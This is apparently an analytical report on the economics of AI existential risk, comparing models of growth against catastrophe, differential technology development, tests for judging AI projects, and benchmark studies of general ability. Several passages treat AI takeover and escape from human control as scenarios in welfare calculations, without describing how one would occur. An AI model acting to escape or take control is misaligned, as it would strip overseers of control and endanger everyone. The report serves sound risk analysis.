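In the thread under Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, a participant quoted at length an objection by Carl Shulman. The model treats safety spending as a choice that humanity makes collectively in its own interest, which Shulman called "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He pointed out that a world that chose that way would have no nuclear arsenals and would have learned enough from SARS to stop COVID-19. Even the largest country is a small part of the world, so most of the benefit of its caution goes to others. Even as countries grow richer, they also keep paying for dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals.

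If nobody ever spent anything on safety in the 2024 model, the hazard would rise with technology without limit. Starting from an annual hazard of 0.1 per cent and annual growth of 2 per cent, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 135 years. If technology stood still instead, it would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years, though catastrophe would eventually come in both cases. The model predicts that people will spend heavily on safety. Under the simulation's settings, a century after the hazard peaked, they would be giving up at least 70 per cent of what they could consume.

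Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that policy falls short. They accept that it may, but answer that slowing down lowers the total risk only if the failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. For AI, Shulman's objection seems stronger to me, because developers compete with each other and each would bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

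Another participant, riceissa, noted that the graphs in the 2019 draft covered hundreds of years, while people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100, and that faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first century. Alex HT replied that different settings could shorten the curve to decades, but granted that if AI arrived within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits might never come. The later simulation also has a long timescale. Less than a tenth of its total risk falls in the 25 years before the peak, and the hazard then takes well over a century to halve, so most of the curve is irrelevant if general intelligence settles humanity's fate within a few decades.

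riceissa also doubted that the world would remain very dangerous if growth stopped. Ord had put the risk from human causes at about 19 per cent over the next hundred years, and riceissa guessed that without new technology it would be between 0.3 and 4 per cent. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies expected later in the century. If today's hazard is 1 per cent per century, he guessed that halting growth would reduce it only to about 0.8, because existing weapons and an unstable climate would remain.

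These two positions are compatible. At 0.8 per cent per century, a stagnant world would take about 2,600 years to accumulate the risk that Ord expects in a single century. A decade of stagnation would therefore be fairly safe, although permanent stagnation would eventually end in catastrophe. The value of that decade depends on whether people use it to make the next technologies less dangerous, because they will still face the rest of Ord's 19 per cent when growth resumes.

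The conclusions are also sensitive to parameters that nobody can measure well. Lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 reduces the chance of long-run survival from 65 per cent to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different conclusion from this family of models. It notes that societies in these models care more about safety relative to growth as time passes, and suggests that safety may therefore deserve more weight than speeding up the economy.

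### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Chad Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much existential risk people should accept in return for growth from AI. In a simple version of his problem, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a chance *m* of extinction each year, and society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Another year is worth the risk as long as

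*v* < *g*/*m*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. As people get richer, *v* rises, and eventually they have too much to lose.

Suppose that AI brings growth of 10 per cent and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, and that *v*, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, starts at 6. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. Raising γ to 2 is a modest change in preferences, but it makes the best policy much more cautious. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a risk of about 4 per cent.

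Speed does not change the total risk here. Doubling both *g* and *m* leaves their ratio unchanged, so society stops at the same level of wealth after running the same risk in half the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's models belong with the third row of the table.

When γ is 2, satisfaction can rise by at most a sixth above its present level, so even infinite wealth would justify a single gamble only if the chance of extinction were at most one in seven. The essay *AI acceleration* reports that Jones found an important exception. People might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer, because extra years of life directly offset the danger of death.

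In his follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones estimates what reducing the risk is worth to people already alive. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3 per cent. How much spending on AI safety is justified still depends on whether it would reduce the risk by much.

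Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare whole futures. In the best one, a well-meaning AI runs a fully automated economy that grows about as fast as computing power, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. In the bad ones, an AI with other goals takes control and humanity dies out, either at once or later. At its simplest, the choice is to build such a system only if

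(1 − *p*) × *W*(good) + *p* × *W*(doom) > *W*(no such AI)

where *p* is the probability of doom and *W* the total welfare in each future. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce *p*. If *p* could not reach zero, the planner would often prefer never to build the system. Only if satisfaction can grow without limit does the good future outweigh the danger, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

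Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of leading AI companies have put *p* at about 10 to 25 per cent. Most of that range is above the one-in-seven limit in the example with γ at 2. They also treat an AI takeover as irreversible and expect a single system to end up in charge. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions can step in at many points would put *p* much lower, and might then decide, by the same inequality, to build the system.

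### Adopting gradually in order to learn

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, takes the risk as given. But people may learn more about the risk over time, which changes how quickly they should adopt a technology. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) lists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman among the economists who study adoption while society learns about harms. The case for gradual adoption is that a few early users can reveal a problem before everyone depends on the technology.

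Suppose that adopting a technology a year earlier gains an industry 1 unit, but causes a permanent loss of 20 units if the technology turns out to be harmful. Early adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1/20, or 5 per cent. If people think it is 10 per cent, most industries should wait while a few low-stakes ones try the technology. Once trials bring the estimate down to 2 per cent, the rest can follow. A more powerful technology may justify a longer wait. If it doubles the gain but triples the possible loss, the threshold falls to 3.3 per cent.

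If society learns from mistakes made while deploying AI, an insurer's letters are a sensible place to start, because mistakes in them do little harm and are easy to notice. This reasoning works less well for existential risk, since nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. It also concerns how widely people use a model, not how fast developers train stronger ones. How much society learns from deployment is an empirical question.

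### Timing for people alive now

Bostrom takes the side of people who will otherwise die of old age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He hopes that superintelligence could greatly lengthen life, and he counts only the interests of people who already exist. If *L*₀ is the number of years they have left without it and *L*₁ the number they could expect if all goes well, launching it raises their life expectancy whenever

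*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

With 40 years left and 1,400 to gain, a chance of catastrophe of up to 97 per cent would pass this test.

The result differs from the 4 per cent in Jones's problem mostly because people stand to gain years of life rather than wealth. Extra wealth is worth less and less to someone who is already rich, but this simple test values the thousandth year of life as highly as the fiftieth. Bostrom then allows for later years being worth less, discounting of the future and progress in safety research, and still finds that high risks are often worth taking.

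If safety improves over time, delaying launch may be worthwhile. Suppose that 1 per cent of people die in each year of waiting and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Ignoring the value of ordinary life during the wait, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. A reduction that large would probably be easy to achieve at first and harder later. For many settings, Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

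Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out most of what people usually mean by existential risk. In a note to the online version, he says he had planned to cover the timing that minimises existential risk but dropped it for length. Someone who values future generations as Christiano does would give far more weight to a small reduction in risk than to a few decades of delay. A commenter on the paper predicted that people would quote the life-years arithmetic as general support for acceleration. The reply was that the paper's ethical stance is only one component of a fuller ethical view, and that it is worth working out what each component implies.

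### Models that run for months

Two models from 2026 apply state and transition risk to the AI industry itself, over months instead of centuries. Both use a scenario in which humanity faces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during a rapid final stretch of AI development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), half of the accumulated hazard is state risk. Going through the same stretch at half speed would double the state risk and leave the transition risk unchanged, raising the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 per cent if the extra time brought no extra protection. If safety research in the extra time cut every hazard by half, the chance would be about 65 per cent. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk in this scenario only if the extra time brings enough protection.

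Gan's model shows how a developer could do the learning. The developer divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. It first puts everything into safety, then follows its original path to stronger models after a delay. Computing power in the scenario doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It can leave much of the rest on safety.

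In one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years, all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss for customers needs only seven and a half months of learning, and that loss is 4.1 per cent over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and as Gan says, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

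Serving customers therefore uses chips that could otherwise go to safety research or the next frontier model. If all computing power went to customers, as in the pause that the AI Futures Project suggests, transition risk would stop during the pause. State risk would continue, and developers would have no computing power left for the safety research that could make it safer to resume development.

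## Tests for whether an advance lowers risk more than it raises it

An AI product can both speed up progress at the frontier and help people prepare for it. Anyone deciding whether to fund, build or restrict such a product needs a way to tell which effect is larger.

### Changing the order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for some dangers, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal for others, such as tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding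 up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, for example, this means developing vaccines and diagnostics early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

Bostrom's own list shows how hard the order is to judge. He put superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and having it early would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, a research organisation, doubts that many people would still call superintelligence protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he wonders whether such classifications merely follow people's current worries, which in 2002 were about nanotechnology. Bostrom also counted surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, while Nielsen expects it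 to raise risk by default.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the idea more usable for research funders and regulators. They start from a specific risk, look at all the technologies that bear on it, and ask whose timing somebody could change. A funder might delay or halt the risk-increasing ones and advance three kinds that reduce risk. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines the three in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*:

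- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do.
- Defensive technologies leave it as it is and protect people from it, as seat belts and airbags do in a car.
- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

In AI, a method for inspecting a model's reasoning would be a safety technology, a system that detects new pathogens would be a defensive one, and a small model built for one job could substitute for a general-purpose frontier model. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, renamed the approach but kept these categories.

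The order of development can matter even within one technology, because safety features that engineers add late often do little. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, took years to adopt them properly and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Sandberg also gives examples of bad predictions. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers then used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists, for example, could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary ones long before anyone built one. He thinks prediction is also more reliable when a technology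 improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He expects the approach to work worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed, and most commercial AI models belong in that group.

Most advocates prefer speeding up protection to slowing down danger. Sandberg reviewed past bans and found that none was completely effective. They worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, and one authority could decide. Frontier AI meets only the first condition. Speeding up protection needs less agreement, because one funder can pay for a protective tool even if no other funder sees its value. Nielsen still finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans, since a ban can leave most people better off even if determined people evade it.

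### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political aim in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks even a decade's delay in technology would be extremely harmful. But he considers AI a special case because it might replace humans as the dominant species, and he does not expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the right technologies.

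Vitalik Buterin calls his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his main argument at length. Buterin wants people to build technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, preferably without relying on a powerful central body. He believes this also leads to freer government, and gives the example of Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade.

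Buterin values decentralisation because efficiency can concentrate power. OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that the same kind of technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. On this view, a product can be dangerous because it is good at routine administration, even if it does not bring general intelligence closer.

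Buterin also ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see everyone wait ten years. A majority chose to wait in all nine, whichever body he named. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of central control is unsurprising.

The idea has attracted some money and organisation. 80,000 Hours advertised a start-up programme for defensive technologies that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. A one-day summit in November 2024 on d/acc, the subject of Buterin's talk *The d/acc Vision*, covered fields including computer security, defence against disease and decentralised AI.

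Buterin concedes that it is hard to sort technologies into offensive and defensive. A missile shield may make a country readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, and a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective overall, and recommends that funders reassess such judgements regularly and seek independent opinions. He also worries that the better defences d/acc promotes may not be enough if some cheap and easy technology could destroy civilisation. The only protection then may be for nobody to learn how to make it.

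### Four tests for AI projects

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt distinguish between speeding up a protective application and shaping the technology underneath it. Collecting examples of past mistakes to train better decision-making tools helps that application and little else. Shaping the underlying technology means helping one approach to AI win out over another. They suggest, for example, favouring agents built from a language model and visible supporting software over agents trained as a single opaque whole, because the first kind is easier to inspect.

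Shaping AI's foundations could have longer-lasting effects than working on a single application, because later developers build on the foundations they inherit. But it may also speed up AI as a whole more, and rich companies may determine which approach wins regardless of what anyone else does. The line between foundations and applications is blurred, because an application can become a foundation for the next generation of AI. One useful test of a forecasting project is whether its results would improve only forecasts or also help the next general model reason better. Estimating how often a gain in one skill spreads to others requires benchmark data.

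Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work in progress, offers a second way to sort projects. It proposes an international AI project with a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and also aim at automating AI research, designing chips or producing something potentially catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen. Many other proposals would give such a project control of all frontier training. The author singles out automated AI research because it could take the world from easily controlled systems to superintelligence very quickly. Governments would limit these dangerous abilities, permit generally beneficial ones such as cancer screening, and encourage those that help people handle the risks, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements. To encourage the last group, they could offer grants,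 prizes or a promise to buy a tool that meets a set standard.

Outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do something prohibited. It is also hard to decide which AI counts as able to meaningfully do AI research, a problem a reader raised in a comment on the note. The author compares this with financial fraud, which is illegal although no law lists every form of it. Only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs, so inspectors could watch each one closely. Close inspection would help with clear attempts to evade the rules, but it would not settle how to classify a model sold for ordinary programming that is also good at AI research.

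A simpler test, from 2016, is whether a project would still seem worthwhile if economic growth did not seem good. Projects fail if their value comes mainly from making people richer or more productive. The insurer's letter-writing model fails because nearly all of its benefit is saved labour, while a system for detecting new pathogens passes. The case for a project that fails depends on the unsettled argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether growth makes the future safer, so failing does not show that the project is harmful.

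Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, proposes asking whether a person's work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wield it. A method that keeps one company's model well behaved doesn't stop an army or a criminal from building another model without using that method. Better-behaved models also sell better, which speeds up the whole industry.

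Most alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, fails this test. Nielsen says that many of the people doing it at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. Sandberg treats alignment as a clear case of a protective technology that should come before powerful AI, and Nielsen himself had counted successful alignment work as protective a year earlier. They disagree partly about what the main danger is. If a single system might soon escape human control, a safety team inside the company that trains it may be the only group able to prevent that, however much the team's success adds to the company's power. Answering a similar objection, Nielsen said that alignment may be necessary but companies will pay for plenty of it anyway, so an extra person does more good elsewhere.

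His test is also hard to pass cleanly. Nielsen admits that work on governance and defence will increasingly depend on AI, and so will strengthen the companies that sell it. For example, a public health agency that builds its own monitoring system on a rented frontier model improves defence but also strengthens the company that supplies the model, and his test is meant to separate these two effects.

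### A worked calculation

These tests sort projects without saying how large the effects are. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's comparison, from the start of this report, can be expressed as a formula:

change in risk = (months lost × risk per month) − (worth of the tool × rise in the chance that it is ready)

"Months lost" is how many months sooner the frontier arrives because of the project. The tool's worth is how much it would lower existential risk if it were ready in time. The numbers below are invented, and "points" are percentage points.

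The project brings the frontier forward by one week. If each month lost adds 0.1 points of risk, this adds about 0.02 points. The project also makes a tool that would lower risk by 0.5 points 10 percentage points more likely to be ready in time, which removes 0.05 points. On balance, the project lowers existential risk by a little under 0.03 points. The table shows how far each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the project did more harm than good.

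| Side | Input | Value in the example | Harm exceeds benefit if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | How much sooner the frontier comes | 1 week | more than about 15 days |
| Cost | Risk added per month lost | 0.1 points | more than about 0.22 points |
| Benefit | Worth of the tool if ready in time | 0.5 points | less than about 0.23 points |
| Benefit | Rise in the chance that it is ready | 10 points | less than about 4.6 points |

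An error of a little over a factor of two in any one input reverses the answer, and smaller errors in several inputs can together do the same. For example, if the frontier came a week and a half sooner and each lost month raised risk by 0.15 points, the project would be very slightly harmful.

Someone persuaded by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that faster progress usually makes the world safer might enter a negative number for the risk per month, and bringing the frontier forward would then count as a second benefit.

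The 10-point rise in readiness depends on when the tool would be built without the project. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next five years, and the tool is useless if it comes later than the danger. If the project delivers the tool six months sooner than it would otherwise be built, the chance that it is ready in time rises by 10 points, because six months is a tenth of five years. If a company would have built the same tool two months after the project did, the gain is only about 3 points and the project fails the test. To break even, the project has to deliver the tool nearly three months sooner than it would otherwise be built.

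Forethought accepts that markets will supply many useful applications soon after they become possible. It thinks a project might speed up the most obviously profitable ones by only weeks or months, but those that are less rewarding or harder to envision by many months or even years. Nielsen's account of safety helps identify the applications that markets are slower to supply. When three Comet airliners, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and bore it themselves. Markets do much worse when the harm is diffuse, distant or hard to measure. Even a very valuable protective product may earn its maker little. Nielsen says COVID-19 vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created. A tool for verifying arms treaties is therefore a better candidate for outside money than one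 that helps retailers predict demand.

New general models can also shorten the head start. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of earlier automatic translation tools, which deep learning made obsolete. If in two months the next frontier model will do the tool's job without special preparation, the project makes that capability available only two months sooner, just as it would if a competitor were going to release the same tool then. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, or producing things that outlast a particular model, such as good datasets.

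A project's added risk also depends on what would have happened without it. If rival developers would have reached the frontier at almost the same time, the project brings it forward by less than a week. Anyone who discounts the benefit of a protective tool because the market would have built it anyway should discount the added risk in the same way. The two discounts may differ in size, though, because far more money goes into advancing the frontier than into treaty verification.

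If the example tool lowers risk by 0.5 points when used well but misuse would add more than about 0.27 points, the project does more harm than good. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could let people extort others with credible threats, or let humanity commit itself to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well. The tool's effect may also be hard to predict. If it is as likely to raise risk by 0.5 points as to lower it by 0.5, its expected effect is zero. The project breaks even only if the builders are about 73 per cent sure that the tool will lower risk. That is a fairly demanding standard for anything with indirect effects, given the record of Maxim and the Soviet censors.

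### Four products compared

Invented inputs for four products show how much the answers can differ. The last column gives the net change in existential risk, so a minus sign means the product makes people safer.

| Product | Frontier comes sooner by | Risk added | Worth if ready in time | Rise in chance of being ready | Risk removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-screening model | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
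| General coding assistant | 4 weeks | 0.092 | 0.5 | 5 points | 0.025 | +0.067 |
| Forecasting tool | 1 week | 0.023 | 0.5 | 10 points | 0.050 | −0.027 |
| Translation app | 1 day | 0.003 | 0.1 | 1 point | 0.001 | +0.002 |

A cancer-screening model trained only on medical images barely changes existential risk. It is worth building because it saves lives, which is also why Forethought would simply permit it. It passes the 2016 test because people would want to survive cancer even if the economy had stopped growing. The answer to Nielsen's question depends on who supplies the model. A hospital that runs its own narrow model builds capacity outside the AI companies. If it sends scans to a general frontier model instead, its payments help to train the next one, so the zero in the table is too low.

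The general coding assistant does badly on every test. Its main benefit is more software for less labour, so the argument for it depends on the case for growth. It brings revenue to the developer, whose own researchers can use it to build a stronger model. It also comes close to the ability that Forethought most wants to limit. It can help safety researchers and people who repair security flaws, since both write code. But companies already compete to sell such assistants, so an extra project makes one only slightly more likely to be ready when safety work needs it. With the other inputs unchanged, the assistant would have to be worth about 1.8 points to break even. If it brought the frontier forward by only one week instead of four, it would come out roughly even, so the four-week figure needs evidence from company records and from measurements of AI researchers at work.

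A forecasting tool has the same inputs as the worked example. Forethought would encourage it, and its value does not depend on economic growth, because a government that foresees a danger can prepare for it at any level of income. All this assumes that the tool improves people's forecasts, which only trials can establish. The effect on risk also depends on who owns the tool. A forecasting service open to legislators, journalists and rival governments spreads capacity in the way Nielsen wants. If one AI company keeps the tool to itself and uses it to choose its next research projects, frontier capabilities may arrive more than a week sooner, and the public may be no better prepared.

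The translation app changes existential risk so little that it hardly matters whether the net effect is to raise or lower it. Most of its uses are in travel and trade, so it earns little credit under the 2016 test beyond the case for growth. It might help negotiators or disease monitors who lack a common language, but commercial developers already have good reasons to build it, and a later general model may do the same job. A small version that runs on a phone does little to make the leading companies more powerful. Somebody who wanted the app to reduce existential risk would do better to work on a language or specialist vocabulary that commercial developers neglect, such as the terms that health workers in a remote region use to report an outbreak.

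## Benchmark evidence: do useful skills and general ability rise together?

The comparison of four products assumed that a general coding assistant brings the frontier four weeks closer and a translation app only one day. Whether that gap is realistic depends partly on whether making a product more useful also makes the model behind it more general. The main evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that developers and outside groups use to score models.

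### Five ways to make AI more useful

Lower running costs mostly give more people access to capabilities that leading models already had. On an index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Google's small Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 in April 2026, almost as high as the 142.7 scored by OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024. Lower costs also help developers advance the frontier in one way, because some training methods require a model to attempt the same kinds of problem a huge number of times, and a developer that halves the cost of an attempt can afford twice as many.

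Better interfaces let a model open files, run programs or send messages. They widen what the model can do but don't add to its general ability, because the model itself is unchanged. Software that lets a model write and run code unattended is as useful in an AI laboratory as in an insurance company, whereas a link to an insurer's claims database does nothing for AI research.

Specialist data can be kept outside a model or used to train it. With document retrieval, a program finds the relevant passages in a trusted collection and adds them to the model's prompt with the question. The insurer's policy wordings then improve only its own letters. If a developer instead trains its next general model on specialist material, every customer gets a model with that knowledge.

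A small gain in reliability can turn an assistant that needs supervision into one that works alone. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes it 90 per cent of the time. But some gains in reliability are narrow. For example, a program that checks whether every policy number in a letter exists improves only the reliability of those letters.

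Larger-scale training is the most direct way to improve the most capable models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Since 2024, developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 6 for other models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers changed other things at the same time.

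A single release usually combines several of these improvements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price, output up to 30 per cent faster, and better coding, reasoning and vision.

### Extracting one score from many tests

To measure general ability, researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale the columns to the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its general ability score.

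The usual summary is the share of all the variation in the table that this one score accounts for. If *b* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, then

share = (1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*)/*b*

If twelve tests were unrelated, the share would be 1/12, or about 8 per cent. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found an average correlation of 0.675 among twelve tests of chat models. For that average, the formula gives a share of 70.2 per cent, close to the 70.8 per cent reported in the paper. The share therefore adds little information beyond the average correlation.

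Later work with newer models and harder tests finds similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a closely related method, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, models before chat training | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
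| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 versions, some of the same model at different effort settings | 12 | 79.4% |

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites an earlier study of 591 models in which the first component captures 66 per cent of the variation in scores. The lowest figure, about half, comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. That analysis covers a wider range of tests, including video and computer games, and fills many gaps in its table of scores with estimates from similar models.

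Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal components don't account for the quirks of a single test, such as an odd answer format, so these can affect the general score. Factor models treat these quirks as error.

Scores on tests of whether AI agents behave safely are much less closely correlated. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the first component explains 48.7 per cent of the variation, and scores on one of the safety tests are negatively correlated with capability. The paper does not infer a general safety factor.

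### How the Epoch index works

Principal components need every model to have taken every test, which is rarely true of models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows a solution from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

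1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

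The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very high nor very low. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is at 162. Google DeepMind funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its safety researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch owns the index.

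Epoch AI's index is built on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Epoch reports that the predicted scores closely match the actual ones, which is evidence that general ability is a single thing. The index's steady rise adds no further evidence, because any such index would reduce ability to one number. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

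### Do the useful skills belong to the general score?

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability, the concern behind judging safety work by its capabilities externalities. Two of their results concern usefulness. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between answers from two anonymous models, produces ratings that correlate with a general capability score at 0.62. For MT-Bench, where a language model grades 80 conversations in a way meant to match human preferences, the correlation is 0.79. User preferences therefore correlate with general ability about as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlate with one another.

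Zhu asked the same question about paid work, which four of the leaderboard's twelve tests imitate. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, and the other two test agents that deal with customers. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A plain average of a model's other eleven scores predicted 77 per cent of the variation in its score on a paid-work test. Describing the model by three numbers instead of one raised this to 81 per cent, which suggests that some structure lies outside the general score, but the gain disappeared with a different family of statistical methods.

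The eleven other scores include the remaining paid-work tests, which makes the prediction easier. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four paid-work tests at once would have been more rigorous, and that nobody has shown from this data that the scores predict how a model performs in a real office.

### Why rising together does not show transfer

None of these correlations shows that improving one skill improves the rest. Suppose a developer has one team working on tax questions and another on robot control, and neither team's work helps the other. If each team raises its own score before every release, the two scores will still correlate strongly across releases.

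Epoch's essay on "Claudiness" calls the two possibilities the deep world and the contingent world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all, which produces much the same benchmark results as in the deep world.

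Release dates make the problem worse. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in models' general scores. Removing the date trend from every test lowers the leading factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the margin of error is wide enough to include no drop. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and gives a similar warning, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

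The essay's title comes from the second component, which is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score higher on it if they are better at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models had the highest scores, and GPT-5 had one of the lowest. The essay treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. It treats the large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries as stronger evidence. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its new model had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This ability could have transferred from coding or come from deliberate work on mathematics. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they do not know what the model was trained on.

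Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on another give more direct evidence:

- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. Training on code helped a model that already followed instructions on most other tests, but it made the answers of a rawer model too rigid.
- *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model on one subject at a time. Mathematics improved whichever subject it trained on, science improved somewhat, and logic and puzzles hardly improved without their own training material.
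- *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports gains on all six coding benchmarks it tried, including gains of 8 to 20 percentage points on four that came out after the training data was collected.

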